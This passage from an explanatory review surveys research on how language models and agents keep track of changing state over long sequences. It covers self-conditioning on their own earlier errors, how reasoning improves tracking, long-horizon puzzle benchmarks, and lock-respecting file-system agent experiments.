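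Sinha and colleagues found both effects, but size helped with only one. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they became less accurate as the history filled with errors, an effect called self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning follows from how language models learn. Training rewards models for continuing a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors. Larger models are better at matching their context, so there is little reason to expect size to fix this.

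Self-conditioning differs from carrying one wrong number forward, which turn accuracy doesn't penalise. Serval tested whether a model carries an error forward by adding ten to the count in one of Qwen3-8B's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, although it added one correctly each time. When Serval put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. An agent with a wrong belief about a file can both keep that error and become more likely to make new ones.

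Removing a model's replies can help even when nobody has tampered with them. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, 48 maths problems, one piece of information at a time. It solved 33 with its earlier replies in the context and 43 without them. In a second test, with 100-turn conversations about budgets and stock, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy more than 50 points higher. The summary removed the model's replies, but it also shortened the context and supplied part of the answer, so it is hard to tell from this test which of these changes helped.

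Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent runs that other researchers had collected and annotated from ALFWorld, the simulated household; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and web searches. They looked for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed, and judged that 48% of the ALFWorld failures, 33% of the WebShop failures and 20% of the GAIA failures resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it has a bad plan or no better option. The percentages don't establish that early mistakes caused later ones, because the runs weren't compared with versions that lacked the early mistake.

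### Why reasoning might break the pattern

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken the tendency to continue a text in its existing style. Alternatively, the models may avoid self-conditioning because the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so they work on each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they must have been adding up the words again instead of updating the last total.

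Some of their other experiments fit the idea of a fresh start. Non-thinking models improved when they saw only the most recent turns, which is enough for a running sum because the last total is all a model needs from earlier turns. Gemma 3 models with a step-by-step prompt still self-conditioned, but this result fits either explanation, because they had not been trained like Qwen3 and they stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the context. Telling models to recheck their last total and recalculate if necessary worked poorly. Gemma 3 did better at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen3 with thinking barely improved, sometimes making new arithmetic errors during the check.

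Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can also do harm. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers through 196 tool calls and rotate their roles after each round, and one slip would ruin the result. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that finished gave the right fingerprint, and another 71 runs, some of them abandoned during development, gave none. Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. It also collapsed when they moved the same text from the reasoning field to the visible reply. Missing information can't explain the second collapse, so the model may depend on receiving its earlier reasoning in the format used during training.

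In the running-sum task, the model can easily recompute the sum from the beginning because every word remains in the conversation. This takes more reasoning with each turn, and an agent that has lost its early tool calls cannot do it.

Some newer reasoning models still track state less accurately when the context includes their own earlier replies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, measured how well 17 models kept track of a changing state. They averaged 61% with their earlier replies in the context and 75% when it contained essentially only the user's messages. With thinking on, Kimi K2.6 scored 61% and 84%, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 57% and 71%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's two scores were almost identical. The test did not control how many errors the replies contained, so the gap does not directly measure self-conditioning, but it suggests that the result for Qwen3 on running sums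 does not hold for every reasoning model and task.

### How many steps fit in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave each model the whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The table shows these lengths and the error rate per step that would give 80% accuracy if errors were independent.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
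|---|---|---|
| Best models answering directly | about 6 | 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |

The models that answered directly included DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, so size alone did little here. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100 steps. The large gaps between reasoning models correspond to small differences in per-step accuracy. GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the equivalent per-step accuracies are 99.99% and 99.81%. The lengths are uncertain because the researchers used only 20 to 50 lists for each of the leading models. With 20 lists, an observed accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%.

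These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the reasoning models in the table. The closest tests from 2026 use other tasks, but they also find a large gap between direct answers and reasoning. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gave models statements that certain items are equivalent, then asked whether two of the items must be equivalent too. Without reasoning, the error rate was about 4% when one statement settled the question, 58% when it took a chain of two and 85% when it took three. An error rate well above 50% on a yes-or-no question means the model usually treated linked items as unrelated. Reasoning models' error rates stayed below 1%, although they rose as the chains got longer.

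### How reasoning models keep count

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the extra text helps, using a task in which the model has to count up to 20 short records scattered through a long, unrelated passage. It compared thinking with direct answers in 12 groups of models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Thinking raised average accuracy in every group, by 28 to 63 percentage points. In shorter passages, the median accuracy of direct answers fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty.

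When Qwen3-8B answers directly, its attention spreads over all the records at once just before it gives the total. The resulting internal signal is noisy, and the signals for neighbouring counts overlap. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity correctly identified how many records the model had passed only 46% of the time. With thinking, the model lists the records one by one and attends mainly to the next record in the passage. The same kind of classifier then identified the position in the list 98% of the time.

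A classifier may detect a pattern that plays no part in the model's behaviour, so Shan and colleagues tested whether changing the model's internal activity changed its output. They used lists without numbers, so the model had no written count to copy, and inserted the activity from one item at the item before. If the model uses that activity to track how far it has got, it should skip a record. Qwen3-8B did so in 24 of 30 trials, compared with none in the control trials, and Gemma-4-E4B did so in 21, compared with two. Almost all these runs then continued with the next record after the skip, without further intervention. The inserted activity carried information about the particular record as well as the count, so it isn't clear how much the count alone contributed.

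Once the list was complete, the model took its answer from the list rather than the passage. Accuracy did not change when the researchers blanked out the model's internal representations of the original records. Blanking out the representations of the written list reduced accuracy from 97% to 1% in Qwen3-8B and from 70% to 15% in Gemma-4-E4B. In this task, the written reasoning therefore holds the state that the model uses.

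The mechanism does not seem to require reinforcement learning. It partly appeared when Shan and colleagues switched thinking off and told the models to list the records. They also trained two small transformers from scratch by ordinary text prediction, and the one trained on written lists reached 95% accuracy, compared with 21% for the one trained to give the total directly. Reasoning training may still make a model more likely to write such a list without being told to, or to write it more accurately.

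Long contexts remain a problem even with thinking. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on five records fell from 100% to 43% when the passage grew from about 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as the horizon formula. If each lookup fails with probability γ, the whole count succeeds with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ for N records, so a small rise in γ reduces accuracy much more on long counts than on short ones.

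### What running sums leave out

Running sums and counts are easy in theory, because the additions can happen in parallel. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this for lists given in one turn, but argue that giving the words one at a time forces the model to work in order. This is only partly true, because by turn 100 all 100 words are in the prompt, and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from adding them all again in parallel. They also had models multiply chains of two-by-two matrices, where order matters and the parallel shortcut for sums is not available. Without reasoning, even the largest models could not multiply two matrices, while with reasoning they managed much longer chains. The failure at two matrices suggests that the arithmetic within a single step was already too hard for models answering directly, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about long sequences.

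Every step in the main test is also simple and of the same kind. GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers, but it did far worse in a Megagon Labs test that required calculating a value by calling functions that depend on one another's results. Its success rate fell from 72.5% when five functions were needed to 15% when twenty were. The task includes choosing which function to call, so planning mistakes probably account for some of the difference. However, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a limit of roughly 20 to 30 steps for several open models on exact sequence tasks, so planning may not be the only reason for such short limits.

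Finally, a running sum exists only in the text. No command can fail, nobody else can change the total, and correcting the history removes the whole error. An agent's error can remain outside the text even after its history is corrected. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each run, and counted how many of the next two or three entries that still needed a correct value got one. Adding a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value raised the share to 66%, from 51% with a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value all along lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The grid still held the wrong value, and the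 models may have treated the entries in the history as finished work.

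## Experiments in which reasoning models still fail on long or hard sequences

Adding numbers is a relatively easy test, and reasoning models fail after far fewer steps on some other tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), the best-known example, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made any size. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of counters (Checkers Jumping), taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat (River Crossing), and rearranging stacks of blocks (Block World). Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Including the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt did not help, so choosing the moves was not the models' only difficulty.

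Critics replied that part of the collapse came from the test. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves (*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, 2026), so 15 disks take 32,767. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected to grading such long outputs without allowing for corrections. Even if each token is right 99.99% of the time, only 37% of 10,000-token outputs will be perfect. The comment also pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four can take any number (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three with six or more pairs and counted every answer as a failure. In another reply, Khan and colleagues objected that the models had no tools.

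The unsolvable puzzles were a mistake, and output length probably explains some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. But as Shojaee and colleagues replied, most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Checkers Jumping with N counters on each side takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 when N is ten, and models failed on it sooner than on Tower of Hanoi. The objection about tools is fair if the question is whether a model can be useful, but a model that writes a program to generate the moves hasn't tracked the disks itself. The dispute matters less now because newer models have replaced the ones it was about.

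*LongCoT* avoids the grading problem by using problems with short answers that a program can check, although reaching an answer can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Its 2,500 problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, and leading models can do each individual step. At release, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both models now have successors, so these scores are only a baseline. The problems also require planning across many interdependent steps, so a low score may reflect poor planning as much as poor tracking.

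### Sorting a list by swapping neighbours

*The Deterministic Horizon* aims to measure state tracking more directly. Its main puzzle shows the model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items in two different orders and asks for a series of swaps between neighbouring items that turns one order into the other. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which ranged from 1 to 60. The researchers graded each answer by applying the model's swaps to the starting list and checking whether the result matched the target exactly, and they accepted solutions that used more swaps than necessary.

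They gave twelve models 5,000 such puzzles under four conditions. In the first, the model reasoned freely. In the second, it was also told the puzzle's depth. In the third, the prompt encouraged it to reason at length, and in the fourth, it could call a search program that returned the shortest solution. In a fifth condition, they fine-tuned only Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 worked solutions. The table gives accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 for nine of the twelve models.

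| Model | Reasoning alone | With the search program | Depth where reasoning alone falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17% | 76% | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 78% | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 85% | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 88% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% | 27 |
| o3 | 38% | 93% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42% | 94% | 31 |

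Knowing the depth raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points, and being encouraged to reason longer raised it by about 1. With the search program, GPT-4o still scored 82% on puzzles deeper than 50, compared with 7% without it.

Handing an exact computation to a program is called tool delegation. In this experiment, the program finds the route and tracks the list, so the model only passes in the two orders and reports the answer. The model's remaining errors came from formatting and copying. The gap of more than 50 points is therefore the most that delegation could gain, and it doesn't measure how much of the original failure came from tracking. A tool that only applied each swap and returned the new list would have separated the effect of tracking from that of route-finding.

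A model that knows the current order of the list doesn't need to search for a route, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the list one step closer to it. But models may not use this rule. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to turn 3 1 4 2 5 into 1 2 3 4 5, and its first swap correctly gives 1 3 4 2 5. It then swaps the 3 and the 4, but writes 1 4 2 3 5 instead of 1 4 3 2 5. The researchers classify this as a tracking error, the most common kind of error in their sample of failed attempts. The swap was also a bad move, because the 3 and the 4 were already in the right order.

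Other tasks in the same paper give the model every step. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% after 21 steps of following a simple automaton, 24 steps of chained arithmetic and 19 steps of tracing variables through Python code. Route-finding therefore can't be the main reason for the short horizons.

### Whether errors become more frequent

*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that the error rate rises as the model works. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate at step d is

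e(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

so it is 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. Adding up these rates over d steps gives roughly 0.02d + 0.0005d², and the probability of making no error is at most e raised to minus that sum. At depth 10 the sum is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which gives 78%. At depth 30 it is 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, or 35%, and at depth 50 it is 1.00 + 1.25 = 2.25, or just over 10%. GPT-4o actually scored 78% at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and below 10% beyond depth 50. The agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the two constants to fit the same data.

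Under the formula, reliability falls to 50% after 22 steps, compared with 35 steps at a constant error rate of 2% per step. Reliability under the formula stays at about 95% for only two or three steps.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) reached a different conclusion from 6,000 trials with five models, on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. Accuracy fell geometrically, as it would with a constant error rate. One possible explanation is that deeper swap puzzles also use longer lists, which give the model more to copy correctly at every step. Two orders of eight items are never more than 28 swaps apart, so all the puzzles deeper than that use 12 or 16 items. The researchers also ran tasks in which the state stays the same size, and these gave similar horizons, but a horizon is a single point on the curve and can't show whether the error rate was rising.

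*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* also tested making models write out the full state as they went, but this did not change the limit. A model can evidently write down every state and still get the updates wrong. The paper also found that 14.5% of correct answers followed from incorrect intermediate steps, so scores based only on the final answer overstate how well models track state.

### The claim of an architectural ceiling

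*The Deterministic Horizon* attributes the limit to the attention mechanism and argues that training can't remove it. The paper suggests that attention delivers less usable information at each step as the reasoning gets longer. Its calculations rule out a simple lack of capacity. The order of 16 items takes 44 bits to specify, and by the paper's estimate a single attention layer in a model like GPT-4o can carry more than 18,000.

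The amount to remember doesn't appear to be the main constraint, because models didn't last much longer on tasks with less to remember. GPT-4o's horizon was 21 steps on automata with up to 16 states, which take at most 4 bits to track, and 22 steps on the swap puzzles, which have more to remember. Llama-3.3-70B's horizons were 29 and 28 steps respectively. The researchers found that attention becomes more spread out as reasoning continues, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the theory requires.

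In the fine-tuning experiment, training on correct solutions raised accuracy by 6.2 points on puzzles of depth 10 or less, but by only 0.9 points on average beyond depth 20 and 0.2 points beyond depth 40. The experiment trained one model with 8 billion parameters to imitate 5,000 examples, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning, more data or a larger model would achieve.

The evidence on scale comes from only four models. Their horizon grows roughly with the square root of model width, but a rule in which it grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.16 fits equally well. Under that second rule, a model would need about 76 times as many parameters to double its horizon.

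Even the four points are doubtful. If Llama-3.3-70B stayed above 50% until depth 28, it must have solved about half or more of the puzzles between depths 21 and 30. Its average beyond depth 20 was 25%, so, given the number of puzzles at each depth, it would have scored only about 6% beyond depth 30. Such a sudden drop wouldn't fit the paper's smooth curve, and GPT-4o scored 18% beyond depth 30 despite a shorter horizon of 22. Accuracy beyond depth 20 was 6 points higher for the larger Llama than for the smaller one, and 11 points higher for the larger Qwen. Size therefore appears to help, but the horizons may exaggerate how much.

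The paper's results also understate what reasoning can do. o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort, and the researchers treat the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds. None of the twelve models is newer than Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The researchers said in their conference talk that reasoning without tools would change their conclusions if it matched the search program's 76–94% beyond the horizon. GPT-5 had already reached 80% over 2,176 additions, though on an easier task.

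### Software, web and database tasks

The same paper extends its claim to more practical work, using 500 tasks from each of three existing benchmarks. The SWE-Bench tasks involve finding a software bug by following at least three variables across two or more files. The WebArena tasks take at least five steps through a simulated website and involve keeping track of a shopping cart or login. The tasks from Spider, a database benchmark, combine three or more tables.

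| Task | Reasoning alone | With an exact tool | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | 24–37% | 86–93% | 19–28 |
| WebArena | 21–33% | 84–91% | 19–26 |
| Spider | 31–44% | 89–95% | 21–30 |

The ranges cover GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They closely resemble the puzzle results, but it is unclear what the tool did in these tasks. In the puzzles, it searched for a path between two known states. Fixing a software bug has no known end state, and the paper doesn't explain how these tasks were turned into search problems. An agent on a real website also sees a new page after most actions, so it can often read the state instead of computing it. These results therefore give little indication of when a working agent would lose track of the state.

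### Sequences longer than those in training

Another experiment suggests that training may extend the length of sequence a model can track. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of a half-billion-parameter model on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 changes, then tested them on sequences of up to 100. One task was to say which way up a coin was after a series of flips, and the other was to track several variables that affected one another. Every version reached 100% accuracy at the lengths it had trained on.

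The researchers compared ordinary chain of thought with a method they call Thinking States. With this method, the model writes a short note after each small piece of input, compresses the note into a fixed number of values, and adds those values to the next piece.

| Longest training sequence | Coin flips, chain of thought | Coin flips, Thinking States | Variables, chain of thought | Variables, Thinking States |
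|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 changes | 12% | 98% | 7% | 34% |
| 20 changes | 38% | 99% | 35% | 87% |
| 40 changes | 64% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

Ordinary chain of thought learned on short sequences generalized poorly to longer ones. On coin flips, two of the model's three scores were well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have given no valid answer or repeated the same kind of mistake. But training on longer sequences raised accuracy on variables from 7% to 88%, even though the test sequences were also longer on average. The architecture did not change, so failing on sequences longer than those in training does not by itself indicate an architectural limit.

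The success of Thinking States suggests that part of the problem is keeping track of one's place in the sequence. A model that writes its reasoning after reading the whole sequence has to go back and find each next change, whereas Thinking States updates its note as each change arrives. Large models can also lose their place. In Pai and Xian's MD5 test, seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, which none of the successful runs did.

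### Sequences designed to mislead

Most of these tests use simple lists of changes. An agent's history also contains old values, cancelled operations and irrelevant changes. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such histories and checked whether wrong answers were values that had once been correct.

In one test, an identifier changed repeatedly, leaving 256 old values and one current value in the history. GPT-4o, which could write one sentence of reasoning before answering, gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases. It answered every question correctly without the old values, so the length of the text did not cause the errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could reason at length, answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. Repeated overwriting seems to be largely solved for current reasoning models, at least at this length.

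Stale notes also mislead weaker models more. In dialogues about personal preferences, the researchers repeated an old preference and stated that it no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference 37% of the time when this reminder came just before the question, and 15% when it came much earlier. GPT-4o never did so in either case. When the old preference was repeated without the statement that it no longer applied, GPT-4o answered with an old preference 19% of the time. Some of those answers may be reasonable, since a user who repeats an old preference may have changed their mind again.

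Reasoning models also did well on longer tasks with many kinds of distraction. In 24 scenarios, they had to book venues or schedule sessions from histories of 24 or 96 instructions, some of which withdrew or overrode earlier ones. Most instructions in the longer histories concerned other projects, and the histories also contained old plans that later changes had invalidated. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each made the best choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. Their other responses were unusable or cut off, so the researchers found no clear wrong choices.

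### Two thousand handoffs

Newer models did fail when the history became much longer and each change depended on the ones before. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations on 16 storage slots. Each operation cycled the contents of two, three or four slots, but only operations marked as committed and belonging to the production system counted. The task was to identify which item was in a particular slot at the end of the log.

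GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the current contents of the slots. Opus named an item that had been in the slot earlier 13 times and reached its limit of 128,000 tokens nine times.

Whether a model finished depended heavily on the method it chose. The quicker method is to start from the slot in question and trace its item back through the sequence. All 31 of Opus's completed answers described this method. In six of the nine attempts that ran out of tokens, Opus had started to replay the contents of all 16 slots from the beginning. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in four trial runs and finished none of them. *LEAPS* (2026), another test of long sequences, also reports that many models worked through every operation one by one until they ran out of tokens.

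Even the efficient method can fail because of a single mistake. In one log, Opus correctly traced 210 moves backwards over about 1,500 operations, then misread one cycle and followed the wrong slot from there.

Much of the difficulty seems to be deciding which operations matter. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four trial logs, but solved all four when the researchers removed the operations that did not affect the item in question. It also solved all four when those operations stayed in the log but were marked as cancelled, so the log did not have to be shorter for the model to succeed. A larger version of this comparison ended early, but all 18 answers collected by then were correct. In the original logs, whether an operation matters depends on where the item is at that point, so if the model misses one move, it then looks for operations on the wrong slot.

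Delayed changes may also make state tracking harder. In a smaller test, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, much as an agent's request may wait for approval. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the same changes appeared on the lines where they took effect. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the horizon is 20 steps in one task and 2,000 in another

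The last column uses the error formula from the running-sum test to put these results on one scale. It shows the constant error rate that would produce each success rate, assuming a complete search takes about 280 moves. That length is a rough estimate from a single example, the log that Opus traced.

| Task | Model | Steps | Success | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | GPT-5 | 2,176 | 80% | 1 in 9,750 |
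| Storage log | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 280 | 58% of completed answers | about 1 in 500 |
| MD5 with arithmetic tools | gpt-oss-120b | 196 | 62% of finished runs | about 1 in 400 |
| Storage log | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 280 | 23% | about 1 in 190 |
| Neighbour swaps | o3-mini | 31 | 50% | 1 in 45 |
| Python traces | GPT-4o | 19 | 50% | 1 in 27 |

Better models explain only part of this range. DeepSeek-R1 added more than 100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 50% after 29 swaps, so the difficulty of each step must also matter. In a running sum, the model looks up one small number and adds it. In a swap puzzle, it chooses a move and rewrites a list of up to 16 items. The arithmetic chains in *The Deterministic Horizon* involve multiplication and numbers of up to six digits, so a model can easily get a step wrong even if it has followed the sequence perfectly.

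The amount of reasoning also differed. Opus used between 36,000 and 103,000 tokens for each completed storage log. In the swap puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 2,100 tokens on average, with visible output limited to 8,192 tokens. Few of the failed attempts the researchers examined had reached that limit, but the models may have stopped checking their work long before it.

Order also matters in swaps and handoffs, where a mistake about one position can change the meaning of every later operation. With a sum, a model can check its answer by adding the numbers in a different order, and a mistake in the total doesn't affect which numbers come next.

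In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, accuracy on repeated additions fell to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. This may be consistent with the running-sum result. If each update takes about ten tokens, the sequences contained 1,000 to 6,400 updates, a range that includes the length at which GPT-5's accuracy on sums fell to 80%. Each update is also harder than a simple addition because the benchmark has several variables, and their values wrap around after reaching a maximum.

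So no single number of steps describes what a reasoning model can track. At the error rates in the storage logs, a model would be wrong about an item roughly 4% to 10% of the time after 20 relevant moves, although shorter logs may well be easier. A model that can look at the current state doesn't need to follow most of those moves. Guo and colleagues tested four logs with a correct list of the slot contents inserted before the last 512 operations. With the list, GPT-5.6 Sol went from answering none correctly to answering all four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from two to four.

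## Experiments with agents in small simulated environments

In most of these tests, the model answers one question at the end of a sequence. An agent has to choose an action at every step, and knowing the state helps only if the agent uses it to choose. Small simulated environments let researchers study both whether an agent knows the state and whether it acts on it, because the simulation program holds the actual state at every step. Researchers can grade each action against that state and replay the same moment with different information in the prompt. The simulations lack realism, though, because they are tiny and their rules never change.

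### Locks that flip without a reported value

Mouseli and Moayedi's file system contains three log files and a report. Each is locked or unlocked, and is in either a log folder or an archive. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. The opening message lists all four lock values. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock of a random file and announces which file, but not the new value. The agent can use a turn to look up a file's lock value.

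In one recorded episode, tracking the state of two files could have saved the agent three of its eight turns. The files, beta.log and gamma.log, began locked. The job flipped gamma.log once and beta.log twice, and the agent looked up the file after each announcement, although it could have worked out all three answers from the opening message.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt always contained every earlier observation and command. The researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its own earlier text stayed in the prompt. They counted a violation whenever the agent tried to move or delete a locked file in the log folder. The table gives violations as a share of all attempts to move or delete files there.

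| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text in the prompt | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| yes | commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| yes | commands and visible replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| yes | commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn episodes, reasoning raised the share in which the agent completed the whole task without breaking a rule from 44% to about 75% for Qwen3-8B, and from 35% to between 53% and 65% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the agents were not avoiding violations by avoiding the task. They also did not look things up more often when they reasoned. Qwen3-8B checked a lock about three times per episode when it answered directly, and about one and a half times when it reasoned.

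Most of the drop from 22.8% to about 2% with reasoning seems to come from the agent acting on a fact that is already in the text, rather than from working out new lock values. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the file was locked according to the latest value in the history, and no flip had followed, so the agent had nothing to work out. The same model almost always answers correctly when asked whether the file is locked in saved histories of this kind. The drop alone is therefore poor evidence that reasoning improves state tracking. However, the violations began only after the first announcement, so the changes may have disrupted the agent in some other way, which Mouseli and Moayedi did not test.

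### Larger models in the same file system

Reasoning reduced violations at all five sizes of Qwen3 in the experiment.

| Parameters | Reduction from reasoning, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.4 | 10 to 43 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.7 | 8 to 24 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 15 to 25 |
| 8 billion | 20.5 | 17 to 24 |
| 14 billion | 11.5 | 8 to 15 |

Agents that answered directly improved gradually with model size, while those that reasoned improved sharply between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A model may therefore need a certain level of ability before reasoning helps it much. The smallest model broke fewer locks when it reasoned but did not complete the task more often.

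A reduction of 11.5 points means that the 14-billion-parameter model, answering directly, must still have broken locks in at least 11.5% of its attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning did so in 2.3%. Within this range, switching on reasoning helped much more than nearly doubling the size. The largest model in the range is far smaller than leading models, though, and the direct agent was still improving at that size.

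Mouseli and Moayedi also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version, which learned to predict text but had no later training, including reasoning training. Both received the same plain-text prompt. When they answered directly, their violation rates were similar, at 27.1% for Qwen3-8B and 32.6% for the base version. When they reasoned and could see their earlier reasoning, the rates were 7.6% and 18.9%. The later training seems to have helped mainly by making written reasoning more useful, although it covers much more than reasoning training.

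In the same comparison, both models largely stopped reasoning when the plain-text prompt showed only earlier commands. In more than 80% of turns they wrote fewer than 20 characters before the command, presumably because they were continuing the pattern in the prompt. A developer who trims an agent's history this way could accidentally turn off its reasoning.

### Keeping the earlier reasoning

Over eight turns, keeping the reasoning from earlier turns lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only half a percentage point, well within chance. It also shortened the new reasoning from 8,300 characters per turn to about 3,600. The model apparently reused its earlier reasoning instead of redoing it, without becoming more accurate.

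In sixteen-turn episodes with seven flips instead of three, keeping the reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7% and raised the share of fully successful episodes from 67% to 75%. Keeping only the visible replies did not help. The old reasoning may have become useful because more flips leave more to recompute at each turn, but the experiment did not show which feature of the longer episodes mattered.

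An agent's earlier notes matter more when it does not reason before acting. The researchers took 400 saved decisions per model and had the model choose a command without reasoning first, either with or without its earlier notes. With the notes, violations fell from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the drop came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B also made fewer safe moves of log files with the notes (24) than without them (40). It made 67 safe moves when it reasoned afresh without notes.

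Qwen3.5-9B also made better use of a lock value when the notes paired it with a plan, such as moving or checking the file. Keeping only the sentences that stated a lock value cut violations from 39 to 24, while keeping only those that combined a lock value with a plan cut them to 8.

### When a note goes out of date

An outdated note is a harder test because the agent has to override something it correctly wrote earlier. Mouseli and Moayedi searched saved episodes for moments when the agent's last statement about a log file was still true. From each moment, they generated the next command twice, once with the file unchanged and once after an announcement that its lock status had changed. In 75 cases for each model, the agent had written that the file was unlocked, and the change locked it. The table shows how often the agent moved the file.

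| Current reasoning | Earlier notes | Qwen3-8B, no flip | Qwen3-8B, after the flip | Qwen3.5-9B, no flip | Qwen3.5-9B, after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | removed | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| no | kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| yes | removed | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| yes | kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Moving the file is correct before the flip and wrong after it. Without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 of 75 cases while the note was true and in 31 after the file was locked, so the announcement had almost no effect. With reasoning, it moved the file in 52 cases when that was safe and still moved it in 21 after it was locked, so the announcement changed its behaviour far more. These error rates are much higher than in full episodes because the researchers picked moments when the note and the latest event conflict.

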